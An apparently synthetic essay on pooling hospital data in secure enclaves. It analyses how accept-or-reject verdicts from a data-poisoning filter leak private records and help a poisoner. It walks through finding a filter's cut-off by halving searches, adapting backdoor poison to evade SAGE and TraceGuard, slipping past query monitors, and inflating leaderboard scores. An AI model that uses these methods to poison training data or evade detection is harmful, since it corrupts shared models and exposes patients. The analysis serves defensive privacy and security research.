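# Accept-or-reject verdicts on hidden training data as an aid to poisoners and a privacy leak

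## Checking training data that nobody may see

Organisations with sensitive records, such as hospitals and banks, sometimes train a machine learning model together because none of them has enough data alone. Privacy law often stops them from showing the records to one another or to the company that runs the training, so they need to pool the data where nobody can look at it. A program, rather than a person, then has to check for bad data. When a contributor learns whether a submission passed, the result may reveal a little about whatever the program compared the submission with.

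Suppose 20 hospitals want to train a shared model that diagnoses a disease from patient records. Each has about 5,000 labelled records, which it sends in batches over several months to a protected area of a rented computer. There, a program called the filter decides whether each batch enters the training set and sends the hospital a verdict, which in the simplest form is accept or reject. Some designs add a quality score for how clean or useful the batch looks. The hospitals have good reason to want this feedback. For example, a hospital that exported its blood-sugar values in the wrong unit would want to know before the model is trained on them.

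Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe much the same arrangement with four hospitals, though without the verdicts. The arrangement is still largely a proposal. Allen and colleagues report that organisations today mostly pool such data in ordinary clouds that comply with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and rely on access controls and data-use agreements.

### Enclaves and remote attestation

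The protected area is an enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment. On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read every program's memory, and so can the hypervisor, the software that lets a cloud company run many customers' systems on one machine. But the processor encrypts an enclave's memory and blocks the software around it from seeing or changing what happens inside, so the cloud company can run the consortium's training job without seeing a patient record.

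A hospital connecting over a network can't see any of this, so it needs remote attestation to prove that it is talking to a real enclave with the right program in it. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code loaded into the enclave and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The hospital checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved, and only then opens an encrypted channel into the enclave. *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) proposed joint training on such hardware, and *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021), a survey, finds that most later schemes of this kind rely on attestation to overcome the distrust between the parties. In the design described in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on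 the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018), each participant attests the enclave before handing over the key that decrypts its data, though the prototype assumed the attestation step had been done because of a licensing problem with Intel. *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (2026) recommends the same order when a hospital merely sends patient data to a finished model.

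The signed report is evidence that a genuine enclave started with the approved software, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) puts it, and the strength of that evidence depends on the hardware and its vendor. The report doesn't show whether the software is any good, and *Citadel* (2021) points out that data owners have to review the enclave's code before they can trust it. If all 20 hospitals review the code, a hostile one among them has also read the filter. The data that the filter works with stays hidden from that hospital, along with any cut-off that the filter derives from that data.

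Enclaves also have their own weaknesses. Allen and colleagues explain that current server versions are designed to stop software attacks, and that their makers gave up some resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed. These designs encrypt identical data to identical ciphertext, which the TEE.Fail attack exploited using a device on the memory bus. The chip's manufacturer could also, in principle, issue valid attestations for a fake enclave. A real consortium would have to worry about these weaknesses, but verdicts would leak information even if the hardware were flawless.

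### Poisoning without an inspector

Poison is training data made to damage or steer the model. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks by their aim. In the most studied kind, the backdoor, the model behaves normally until an input carries a particular mark, the trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker wanted. Other attacks aim to make the model misjudge only a few victims chosen in advance, and the crudest lower its accuracy for everyone. Bad data can also come from a hospital that means no harm. Gu and colleagues expect some participants to label data carelessly, and some honest ones to have such weak security that an intruder can send poison under their name.

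In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% by adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data, despite filters meant to remove such points. One hospital in the consortium supplies 5% of the records, a larger share than the poison in that experiment. The experiment favoured the attacker, who could see the clean training data and the test data and knew how the defender trained, and the models were simple linear ones. The older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, which were not designed with filters in mind, all failed to get through. Success therefore seems to depend heavily on what the attacker knows about the filter and its data. An enclave hides the clean data, but verdicts can give an attacker some of that knowledge back.

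An engineer who distrusts a batch of training data would normally inspect it. Here the records are readable only inside the enclave, and showing them to a human reviewer would break the promise under which the hospitals sent them. *SafeNet* (2022) calls poisoning a particularly relevant risk for systems in which the owners contribute their own private datasets. According to *Private Data Imputation* (2025), existing data-cleaning methods work on a single database, so they can't be used on data spread across parties that distrust one another. Rose and colleagues make a similar complaint about multi-party computation, a cryptographic method in which several servers compute on data that none of them can read.

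An enclave allows more checks, since the filter inside it handles decrypted records and can run any statistical test, but no expert can look at the records. Koh and colleagues concede that a poisoned record which satisfies all their statistical rules might look odd to a person, but they are concerned with datasets too large for anyone to read, whereas in the consortium nobody could read even a small one. Gu and colleagues add human inspection at a later stage. Their system keeps a fingerprint of each training record and a link to its contributor, and when the finished model makes a bad mistake, investigators ask the contributor to hand over the suspect record. By then the model has already learned from it, and the method assumes that the contributor cooperates.

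### What a verdict depends on

Filters differ in what they look at, and this settles whose data a verdict can expose.

Some checks use only the submission, such as whether the file has the right format, whether the patient's age lies between 0 and 120, and whether a registered hospital encrypted the batch with its own key. The verdict doesn't depend on the other 19 hospitals' data, so a hospital that receives it learns nothing about them. If the rule is public, the hospital could have run the check itself. Verdicts may reveal a secret rule, which helps a poisoner but exposes no patient. An upper limit for a blood value depends on other hospitals' patients if it was set at the 99th percentile of the pooled records, even though it looks like a fixed rule.

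Other checks compare the submission with other contributors' records. Koh and colleagues tested several. One filter discards records far from the centre of their class (the average healthy patient or the average ill one, for example), and another discards records far from their five nearest neighbours. The verdict is now f(s, R), where s is the submission and R is the hidden reference data, and it carries information about R whenever a change in R would change it.

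Suppose a pool holds nine patients whose average on some blood test is 10, and the filter accepts a new value only if it lies within 3 of the average. A hospital submits 13.5, which is 3.5 away, and the filter rejects it. If the pool also contains a tenth patient, whose value is 20, the average is 11, the submission is only 2.5 away, and the filter accepts it. A hospital that knows the nine values and the tenth patient's test result can therefore tell from one verdict whether that patient's record is in the pool. In a pool of 100,000, the same patient would shift the average by about 0.0001, and would change the verdict only if the submission fell within that distance of the cut-off. Averages over many people therefore protect each of them fairly well, at least against a single submission. The distance to the five nearest neighbours doesn't protect them in this way, because it depends on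 only a few records however large the pool is.

The remaining kind of check measures how a submission affects the model. The enclave trains with the new batch, tests the result on a validation set of hidden labelled records, and accepts the batch if the model remains accurate. The validation records also belong to someone; in the consortium, a few trusted hospitals might set them aside. In machine learning contests, an organiser likewise scores each entry against hidden labels, and *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) observes that the scores can reveal particular labels or at least narrow down the possible ones. The check can expose other contributors as well as the validation patients, because the model being tested has already learned from all the data the filter admitted earlier.

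Accept-or-reject verdicts can cause two kinds of harm. A hostile hospital whose poisoned data is rejected can alter it and try again, learning a little more from each verdict about where the limits lie, until a version passes that still does damage. Any filter with a hidden cut-off has this weakness, whatever the cut-off depends on. The verdicts can also leak private information about the people in the reference data, even to a contributor who has no wish to damage the model. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, warn that scores for the value of training data can reveal whether a person's record was in the training set and whether it was unusual, and that repeated queries amplify the leak. Rose and colleagues give scores only to whole data owners, never to single records, for much the same reason.

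Encrypted memory prevents neither harm. It stops people from reading data inside the system, but the system releases verdicts by design. Allen and colleagues describe a training environment whose only output is the finished model. A filter that returns verdicts to contributors adds another output, perhaps thousands of times. Multi-party computation has the same limit because, by definition, it guarantees only that participants learn no more than they can infer from the output. Attestation confirms that the filter is the one everybody agreed to, but that filter still leaks information through its verdicts.

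### Membership inference and how to measure it

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record is in a hidden dataset. If the consortium pools records of patients with one disease, finding that someone's record is in the dataset reveals that they have the disease.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random dataset, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from that dataset or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker may query the model and must say which kind of record it is. In the hospitals' case, the attacker would see the filter's verdicts instead of the model's answers.

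Carlini and colleagues argue that the share of correct guesses is the wrong way to score an attacker. They imagine two attacks with the same accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, which is a serious breach for the people it identifies. The other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody, which makes it close to useless. They recommend fixing a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly named as members) and reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members correctly named). Attacks with similar accuracy can have very different true-positive rates. On a standard image-recognition task, a simple attack that calls a record a member when the model's error on it is low was right about 60% of the time, but found none of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Their own attack was right 63.8% of the time and found 8.4%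 of the members at that same rate.

False alarms can outnumber correct identifications when most candidates are not in the pool. Suppose a hostile hospital has a list of 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom are in the pool. An attack with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40% flags 600 members and 3,600 non-members, so most of the names it flags are wrong. An attack with a true-positive rate of 8.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 84 members and 9 non-members, so about 90% of the names are correct. But if only 100 of the 10,000 patients are in the pool, even this second attack flags about 8 members and 10 non-members. Rezaei and Liu (2020) stress in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* that most candidates are non-members in reality, so a high rate of false alarms makes an attack impractical.

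These figures come from attacks on a model's numerical outputs, and an accept-or-reject verdict contains far less information. The method may apply to verdicts better than the figures do. Carlini and colleagues train many practice models, some with the target record and some without, and check which group the real model resembles. A hospital that has reviewed the filter's code could simulate the filter in the same way, if it has data resembling the hidden pool.

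### Differential privacy

Measured attack rates only describe the attacks that somebody has tried. Differential privacy bounds all of them at once. In the form that Fu and colleagues give, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

In words, one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ, which is zero in what follows. A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. If a noisy filter accepts a certain submission half the time when Mrs Jones's record is absent, it must accept it between about 45% and 55% of the time when her record is present, because the bound holds in both directions and for rejections as well as acceptances. An observer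 then learns almost nothing about her from one verdict. With ε = 3, the factor is about 20, and her record could raise an acceptance probability from 2% to 40%.

The filter with ten patients fails the test because one record moved its acceptance probability from 0 to 1, and no factor can turn 0 into 1. Every filter without randomness fails in the same way if its verdict can ever depend on a single record, so a differentially private filter must sometimes give wrong answers.

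The definition also bounds the measure used by Carlini and colleagues. Let O be the set of verdicts after which an attacker would declare Mrs Jones a member. The left side of the inequality is then the true-positive rate, and the right side contains the false-positive rate. For her record, with everyone else's held fixed, the true-positive rate is therefore at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an epsilon of 0.1 caps the true-positive rate at about 0.11%, and an epsilon of 3 at about 2%.

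A privacy guarantee must also specify who is protected from whom. Fu and colleagues distinguish publishing everyone's scores from giving each owner only the score of its own record. A verdict belongs to the second case. The hospital knows what it submitted, so the verdict may depend on the submission to any degree and must hide only the rest of the pool. The guarantee also covers only one record, while a hospital contributes thousands. Applying the inequality to k records in turn gives a factor of e^(kε), so at ε = 0.1 a group of 30 patients with the same rare condition gets only the protection that one patient gets at ε = 3. A fact about a whole hospital, such as whether it runs a large dialysis unit, gets practically none. Epsilon also grows with the number of answers, so a filter that replies to 20 hospitals for months needs a privacy budget, which caps the total epsilon.

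## Finding an outlier filter's cut-off from yes-or-no answers

An outlier filter rejects records that lie too far from the others. Suppose the 20 hospitals' filter checks each patient's platelet count, the number of clotting cells in a microlitre of blood. The filter computes the median count in the pooled records and a spread, defined here as the median distance between a patient's count and that median. It accepts a new count only if that count is within three spreads of the median. If the median is 250,000 and the spread is 40,000, the filter accepts counts from 130,000 to 370,000.

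A hostile hospital that knows neither number can find both by repeatedly halving the range each could lie in. It has a value that passes, say 240,000 from an ordinary patient, and can safely assume that 1,000,000 would fail. It submits a record with the halfway value, 620,000. The filter rejects it, so the upper edge is between 240,000 and 620,000. The next halfway value, 430,000, also fails, and the one after that, 335,000, passes. After ten verdicts, the hospital knows that the edge is between 369,883 and 370,625. Ten halvings shrink even a range of 1,000,000 to about 977, so finding both edges to within 1,000 takes about 20 verdicts at most. Here the lower edge needs only eight, because it lies between 0 and 240,000.

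The edges are m − 3s and m + 3s, where m is the median and s is the spread. Their midpoint is therefore the median, and a sixth of the distance between them is the spread. Using the middle of each final interval as its estimate of that edge, the hospital would estimate a median of 250,049 and a spread of 40,068.

No other way of choosing the values guarantees a quicker result than halving the interval each time, because a yes-or-no answer can't be relied on to rule out more than half of the possibilities. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) gives the number of queries for one variable as log₂(G/η), rounded up, where G is the width of the starting interval and η is the desired precision.

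The search assumes that the filter stays the same throughout. If accepted records join the pool and the filter recomputes its median each time, the hospital's test records move the cut-off it is looking for. This hardly matters in a pool of 100,000, where ten extra records would shift the median by less than 10, but in a pool of a dozen they could shift it by thousands.

The search would take a year and a half with one verdict per monthly batch, but the hospital wouldn't need to search at all if the filter gave a verdict on every record. If platelet counts follow a bell curve, this filter rejects about 4% of honest records, or a little over 200 of the 5,000 that a hospital holds. Near the upper cut-off, the counts in those 5,000 records are about 220 apart on average. The hospital could usually locate the cut-off to within a few hundred from the highest count that passed and the lowest one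 above it that failed, having submitted only real patients' records.

### What the median and spread are worth

A poisoner wants to know how extreme its records can be before the filter rejects them. Suppose a hostile hospital supplies 5% of the pool and wants to raise the average platelet count. If it sends counts of 450,000, the filter rejects them all. If it sends 300,000 to be safe, it raises the average by 2,500. Once it knows the cut-off, it can send 369,000 and raise the average by 5,950. That is a change of only 2.4%, and a serious attack would alter many variables and the labels. But Koh and colleagues found that poison designed to get past a filter can still do damage.

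The hospital may not need the verdicts for this if its patients resemble everyone else's. The median of its own 5,000 records will then usually fall within about 2,000 of the pooled median, which is close enough for most poisoning. The verdicts are more useful to a hospital with unusual patients, such as a cancer centre where many people have low counts, because its own records are a poor guide to the pool.

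The same two numbers describe the other hospitals' patients. A median over 100,000 people reveals very little about any one of them, but a filter may compute a separate median for each diagnosis, and some diagnoses are rare. If only 11 patients have a disease, the median is the exact platelet count of one of them.

A hostile hospital could also measure the filter's cut-off twice. Suppose the sixth-lowest count among the 11 is 61,000 and the seventh is 75,000. If a twelfth patient joins with a count above 75,000, the median moves to 68,000, and a second search shows the change. A hospital that knew who might have been referred that month could then infer something about that person's diagnosis. This works only if the filter recomputes its numbers infrequently, say once a month, because with so few patients the hospital's own test records would otherwise hide the change.

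### Filters with many variables

Real filters usually look at many variables together, and most of the theory about them comes from spam. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who can send any message to a test account and see whether the filter blocks it. The spammer has an ideal message, which the filter rejects, and wants the accepted message that differs least from it. They measure the difference with a cost,

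a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵢ is the value of variable i in the message sent, xᵢᵃ is its value in the ideal message, and aᵢ is how much the spammer minds changing it. A poisoner faces the same problem if the ideal message is replaced with the ideal poisoned record.

Lowd and Meek prove their results for linear filters, which multiply each variable by a weight, add up the results and reject anything above a threshold. When the variables are continuous, as platelet counts nearly are, an attacker can find an accepted submission whose weighted distance from the one it wants is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any ε above zero. The number of verdicts it needs grows polynomially with the number of variables and the length of the filter's description, rather than exponentially, as it would if the attacker tried every combination.

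For variables that are simply present or absent, such as words in an email, the guarantee is weaker. The attacker's disguise may need up to twice the minimum number of changes, and the guarantee holds only if all changes count equally. Deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method always does it efficiently, but the attacker can find a good disguise without working out how the filter treats every word.

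These theorems assume that the attacker knows which variables the filter uses, can submit any combination of values, and starts with one accepted and one rejected example. Lowd and Meek left open what happens when the filter's answers are noisy or when its owner retrains it often.

An attack whose query count grows polynomially can still need many verdicts. Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of spam filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages and ran their method 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. Between 16% and 28% of the runs, depending on the filter, could not start because no change the attacker was allowed to make revealed a word that affected the verdict. In the rest, the median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, and the longest run took nearly 6.5 million. More than half of these runs found a disguise that required at most 17% more change to the message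 than the minimum possible.

A hospital with 5,000 records would have to make up patient records to ask 9,000 questions. But Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they expected that an attacker with some knowledge of the subject could succeed with far fewer questions.

Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to filters in which either the accepted region or the rejected region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Balls and boxes are convex. With D variables, and L as the number of halvings that one variable would need, they prove two results for the cost used by Lowd and Meek:

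- If the rejected region is convex, about L + √L·D verdicts are enough, apart from constant factors. No method can guarantee success with fewer than the larger of D and L.
- If the accepted region is convex, a randomised method succeeds with high probability after about D⁵ verdicts, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

An outlier filter usually belongs to the second case because it accepts whatever lies near the centre. With 30 variables and ten halvings, the first formula gives about 105 and the second about 24 million. The constants could change both figures considerably, but the gap between them is very large.

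One general method might need 24 million verdicts, but Nelson and colleagues don't prove that an attacker needs anywhere near that many, so the figure doesn't measure safety. Their attacker knows only that the accepted region is convex. They also assume that the filter is fixed and has no randomness, and that the attacker can submit any point, though they concede that this last assumption may not be realistic. In a hospital consortium, simple format checks would block some points.

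### Public code and secret reference data

A hospital that has reviewed the filter's code before attestation knows much more than the shape of the accepted region. Suppose the code puts the variables on a common scale and accepts a record if its straight-line distance from the average patient is within a set limit. With 30 variables, the hospital is missing 31 numbers: the 30 coordinates of the average patient and the distance limit.

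A ball is symmetrical, so the midpoint of the accepted range along each variable gives one coordinate of its centre. At about 20 verdicts per variable, the hospital would need roughly 600, well within its 5,000 records. For this filter, knowing the code reduces the number of verdicts needed from millions to hundreds.

Public code also lets the hospital interpret what its search finds. The hospital has read the rule that connects the filter's limit to the pooled records, so it can calculate a median and a spread from the two edges. A spammer who finds an unknown filter's limit learns only where the limit is.

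Since the hospitals need to review the code, the filter's secrecy has to come entirely from the reference data. How long the secrecy lasts depends on how much of that data the verdicts reflect. If the filter summarises the pool in two numbers, little about the filter remains secret after 20 verdicts.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that openly relies on hidden reference data. It detects poisoned images by comparing each one with a small set that an expert has verified. In the main experiments, this set contains two clean images from each of ten classes and two confirmed poisons, 22 images in all. A neural network turns every image into a list of 256 numbers, and SAGE removes an image if its weighted similarity to the verified set points to poison at least as strongly as to clean data.

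The training set of 50,000 images contained 500 poisons, each altered so slightly that its label still looked right. Across three attacks at three strengths, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. Without a defence, the two stronger attacks succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials. SAGE discarded at most about 2% of the training set. It was less effective against four backdoor attacks, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time.

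Han and colleagues discuss, but don't test, attackers who adapt to SAGE. They expect adapting to be difficult because an attacker may lack the network's weights and can't know which examples the expert will verify. They make no claim about an attacker who does know the verified set.

The first obstacle would probably disappear inside an enclave, because hospitals that review the filter would want to review the network too. Overcoming the second would depend on the verdicts, which SAGE as published doesn't give because it runs once over a finished dataset. The verified images also come from the training set, so an attacker who made all 500 poisons knows that the two confirmed ones are among them. That leaves only 124,750 possible pairs, and an attacker would need at least 17 yes-or-no answers to be sure of identifying the right one. An actual attack would presumably need more, since the 20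 clean images are unknown as well.

SAGE would also be difficult for a consortium to use, because an expert has to inspect the verified examples and nobody may look at other hospitals' patient records in the enclave. Each hospital could perhaps certify a few of its own records as clean, since the verified set is small, but confirmed poisons would be harder to find.

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a filter for collections of captioned images that has no separate verified set. It compares each example with the rest of the collection, for instance by checking how often a phrase recurs and whether similar images have similar captions. Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Li and colleagues then adapted three of the attacks to avoid TraceGuard, giving the attacker complete knowledge of the filter but none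 of its verdicts.

| Attack and adaptation | Poison that TraceGuard removed | Attack success without the filter | Attack success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 100% | 87.40% | 4.20% |
| BadCLIP++, altered images and four wordings | 1% | 8.07% | 10.20% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 100% | 26.46% | 1.55% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings | 12.67% | 33.88% | 16.49% |

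The adapted BadCLIP++ attack got almost all of its poison through the filter, but the changes that hid the poison also made it ineffective. This supports the idea behind TraceGuard, that poison needs certain detectable patterns to work. The Text-Guided Backdoor is a counterexample, because its poison became much harder to detect and apparently remained just as effective. Its results varied widely between the three training runs, so the exact figures are unreliable. Even so, knowing the code was sometimes enough to defeat the filter without any verdicts.

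Verdicts would still help such an attacker. Detection rates varied widely between the adaptations, and an attacker without feedback has to guess which version will pass. With feedback, it could try several versions and send the rest of its poison in the one that got through.

Rejections could also leak information about other contributors, as TraceGuard's mistakes suggest. On clean collections from a single source, it wrongly removed 5% to 10% of the examples. When Li and colleagues mixed four sources equally, it removed 41% of the examples from one of them, a set of captioned web images. A contributor whose rejection rate jumped like that could infer that others had added a different kind of data.

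### Watching for runs of similar submissions

Searching for a cut-off produces increasingly similar submissions, so the filter could look for that pattern. Nelson and colleagues remark that an attacker who searches outward from its ideal submission makes its intentions easy to infer. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed such a monitor in 2019 to protect image classifiers. It stores each account's earlier queries and raises an alarm when a new one is unusually close to several of them. Blacklight, a later monitor, stores compact fingerprints of the queries and looks for matches across all accounts, so an attacker can't escape by opening new ones. Later researchers found that attackers who adapt their queries to such monitors can often avoid detection and still succeed.

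Monitors of this kind are suited to detecting attacks on image classifiers, which often take thousands of closely related queries. The platelet search takes about 20 queries, and they don't have to look alike because the verdict depends on one value. The hospital can put each test value into a different patient's record without changing anything else.

A monitor that checked only platelet counts would do little better. The last few steps of the search fall within about 1,000 of the cut-off, where an honest hospital with 5,000 patients would have about nine records anyway.

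Honest hospitals would also set off the alarm. A hospital might learn that its batch was rejected, find that it had exported a value in the wrong unit, and submit nearly the same records again with the correction. A monitor could treat a single resubmission as normal and a long run as suspicious, which would probably catch crude searches through dozens of variables. I would be surprised if this made much difference for a filter on one variable.

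### Randomising the cut-off

The filter could instead move its cut-off at random, so that no single verdict can be trusted. Suppose that before each verdict it shifts the upper edge by a fresh random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5,000. A count of 368,000 now sometimes fails and a count of 372,000 sometimes passes, which makes a simple halving search unreliable.

The hospital can undo much of the protection by submitting the same count many times and seeing how often it passes. A count exactly at the true edge passes half the time, and near the edge each percentage point above or below 50% corresponds to about 125 on the platelet scale. After 160 submissions, the observed share is typically off by about four percentage points, so the hospital knows the edge to within about 500. Without noise, it needed ten verdicts for similar precision. The error shrinks with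 the square root of the number of submissions, so halving it would take about 640. Giving identical submissions identical answers wouldn't stop this, because the hospital could change each count by one.

Noise therefore slows the search by a factor that the consortium can choose. Doubling the noise quadruples the submissions needed but also makes more verdicts on honest records arbitrary. At a standard deviation of 5,000, with noise on both edges, each hospital would have about 90 genuine records within 5,000 of an edge. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports an analysis of randomised classifiers that attackers try to reverse-engineer. The defender's best policy tended to be either to randomise uniformly, ignoring how accurate the underlying classifiers were, or not to randomise at all. Neither policy suits a consortium that wants an accurate filter that is hard to probe.

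Drawing the noise once and keeping it would prevent the averaging. If the filter's edge is permanently 374,000 instead of 370,000, repeated submissions reveal only 374,000. This partly hides the true median, but it doesn't hinder a poisoner, who needs the edge the filter actually uses. It also doesn't hide changes in the reference data if the offset stays the same, because the offset cancels when the hospital compares measurements from before and after the change. Fresh noise can provide a formal privacy guarantee, but only if the consortium also limits the number of verdicts.

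## Competition leaderboards and repeated scoring on a hidden test set

On Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, every team receives labelled training data and a test set without labels. A team submits predicted labels for the test set, and Kaggle compares them with the real labels and posts a score on a public leaderboard. The team can then change its model and submit again. A hospital does much the same when it receives a quality score for a batch, alters the batch and resubmits it. In both cases, the score depends on labels that the submitter can't see.

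Filters of this kind that run inside enclaves are still mostly proposals, so there is little evidence of how contributors would use them. Competitions have a long record, and there is a mathematical theory of how misleading repeated scores can become.

The main worry is overfitting to the test set. A team that keeps every change that raises its score partly fits its model to the quirks of the test labels, so the score overstates how well the model handles new data. Some teams may do this on purpose. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, mention participants who might inflate their scores to discourage rivals, or work out the hidden labels and use them as extra training data.

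Kaggle's main precaution is to split the hidden labels into two parts. It computes leaderboard scores from the public part and picks the winner using the private part, and teams don't know which records belong to which. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains that Kaggle also limits how often a team may submit and, to some extent, how precise the scores are. The rounding it describes, to five decimal places, hides very little, because with 4,000 public labels one more correct prediction raises the score by 0.00025.

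### High scores from random guesses

Suppose the hidden test set has 1,000 labels, each 0 or 1, and an attacker with no model submits a random list. The expected score is 50%, but chance usually moves it by a point or two. The attacker keeps any list that scores above 50% and flips every label in any list that scores below 50%, which brings its score above 50% too. After many submissions, the attacker takes a majority vote across the lists for each label.

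In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) ran this attack on 1,000 labels. The score rose from 0.5 to about 0.8 within 1,000 submissions.

A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. The kept lists are right about 51.3% of the time on average. For any one label, about 513 of 1,000 such lists have the right answer, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is right whenever that number exceeds 500, which happens about 79% of the time. On new labels, the combined list would be right half the time, because it uses only random guesses and the leaderboard's feedback on the old labels.

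The attacker only needs to know whether each score is above or below 50%, so accept-or-reject verdicts with a 50% cut-off would work as well as precise scores. A sensible filter would set a much higher cut-off, which random lists would all fail. But an attacker could start with a real model that scores close to the cut-off, change some of its predictions at random and note which versions pass.

Exact scores allow a simpler attack. The attacker changes one prediction at a time and sees whether the score rises or falls, which reveals all 1,000 labels in 1,001 submissions. The majority vote does better when submissions are scarce. With 100 submissions, changing single predictions would bring the score to about 55%, while the vote would bring it to about 60%. The vote also works when the attacker doesn't know which labels belong to the public part, whereas changing one prediction at a time would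 waste submissions on private labels.

Hiding the scores and showing only ranks doesn't help if the ranks are exact. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts. One submits a random list of predictions, and the other submits the same list with one prediction changed. The ranks show which list is better. The attacker then changes another prediction in the better list and submits it from the account that is behind. If that account overtakes the other, the change was right. By repeating this, the attacker eventually reaches a perfect score without seeing any scores.

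### Counting the possible submissions

The number of different submissions an attacker could end up making limits how far any attack can inflate a score. Suppose every answer is yes or no, and the attacker follows a fixed strategy in which each submission depends only on the answers so far. Each answer then leads to one of at most two next submissions, so after k answers the strategy can end in at most 2^k different submissions.

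The attacker could have written out all of these before anyone collected the hidden labels. For a single submission written in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, applies. The probability that its measured accuracy on n independent records differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of the 2^k submissions is at most 2^k times as large. Setting that product equal to a small probability b and solving for ε gives the limit. With probability at least 1 − b, the final submission's measured accuracy is off by at most

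√((k ln 2 + ln(2/b)) / (2n)).

Strategies that use random choices obey the same limit, because the attacker could make all those choices beforehand. Hardt and Recht (2021) apply the same argument to exact scores in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. A score on 1,000 labels can take 1,001 values, so k scores can lead to up to 1,001^k different final submissions. Each score therefore counts for about as much as ten yes-or-no answers.

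The table compares these limits with the expected gain from the majority vote on 1,000 labels, in percentage points. The limits hold with 95% probability. "None" means the formula gives more than 50 points, which does not restrict an attacker who starts at 50%.

| Answers received | Gain from the majority vote | Limit with yes-or-no answers | Limit with exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 9 | 27 |
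| 100 | 10 | 19 | None |
| 1,000 | 29 | None | None |

The attack achieves about half the limit for yes-or-no answers. Both grow roughly with the square root of k, so the formula isn't merely pessimistic. Ten times as many labels would reduce the limit by a factor of about three. With 10,000 labels and 20 verdicts, the limit would be 3 points.

The danger comes from adapting submissions to earlier scores. If somebody wrote 1,000 submissions in advance and sent them all regardless of the scores, there would be only 1,000 possibilities to consider instead of 2^1,000. With 95% probability, every score would be within about 7 points of its true value. The random lists in Zheng's attack are written in advance like this, and their scores are accurate enough. Only the combined list depends on earlier scores, and its score is wrong by about 30 points.

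The formula assumes that the hidden records are independent and that the attacker knows nothing about them except the answers. A thousand readings from 50 patients would give much weaker protection than one reading from each of 1,000 patients. The formula also does not measure privacy. A score that is accurate to within a point can still reveal one patient's label when an attacker changes a single prediction.

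### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed an algorithm, the Ladder, that answers most submissions by repeating an old score. It works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as 0.01.
2. When a team submits, the algorithm calculates the submission's error rate on the hidden labels.
3. If the error is lower than the team's best reported error by more than η, the algorithm rounds the new error to the nearest multiple of η, reports it and stores it as the team's new best. A team's first submission always counts as an improvement.
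4. Otherwise, the algorithm reports the old best again.

Suppose a team's best reported error is 0.24. If its next submission has an error of 0.235, the leaderboard still shows 0.24. If the one after that has an error of 0.228, the leaderboard shows 0.23.

A team that submits 1,000 random lists therefore learns almost nothing from most of them. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so with a step size of 0.1 a team can improve its reported error at most about 11 times, however often it submits. A list of which submissions brought an improvement, with the new errors, describes everything the team has learned. By Blum and Hardt's count, that list takes at most (1/η + 2) log₂(4k/η) bits, where η is the step size and k is the number of submissions. This is about 184 bits for 1,000 submissions and about 303 for a million, compared with a million bits for a million ordinary yes-or-no answers.

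Putting 303 in place of k in the formula above shows what this achieves. With 10,000 labels, chance can mislead the leaderboard by about 10 points after a million submissions. The step size can add up to 10 more. A smaller step would reduce the second error but allow more improvements, which would increase the first. The best compromise gives an error of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden labels. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with √k.

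Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n), even when teams write all their submissions in advance. To halve the error, an organiser needs about eight times as many labels under the earlier formula and four times as many under this one. Blum and Hardt leave open which formula is closer to the lowest error achievable.

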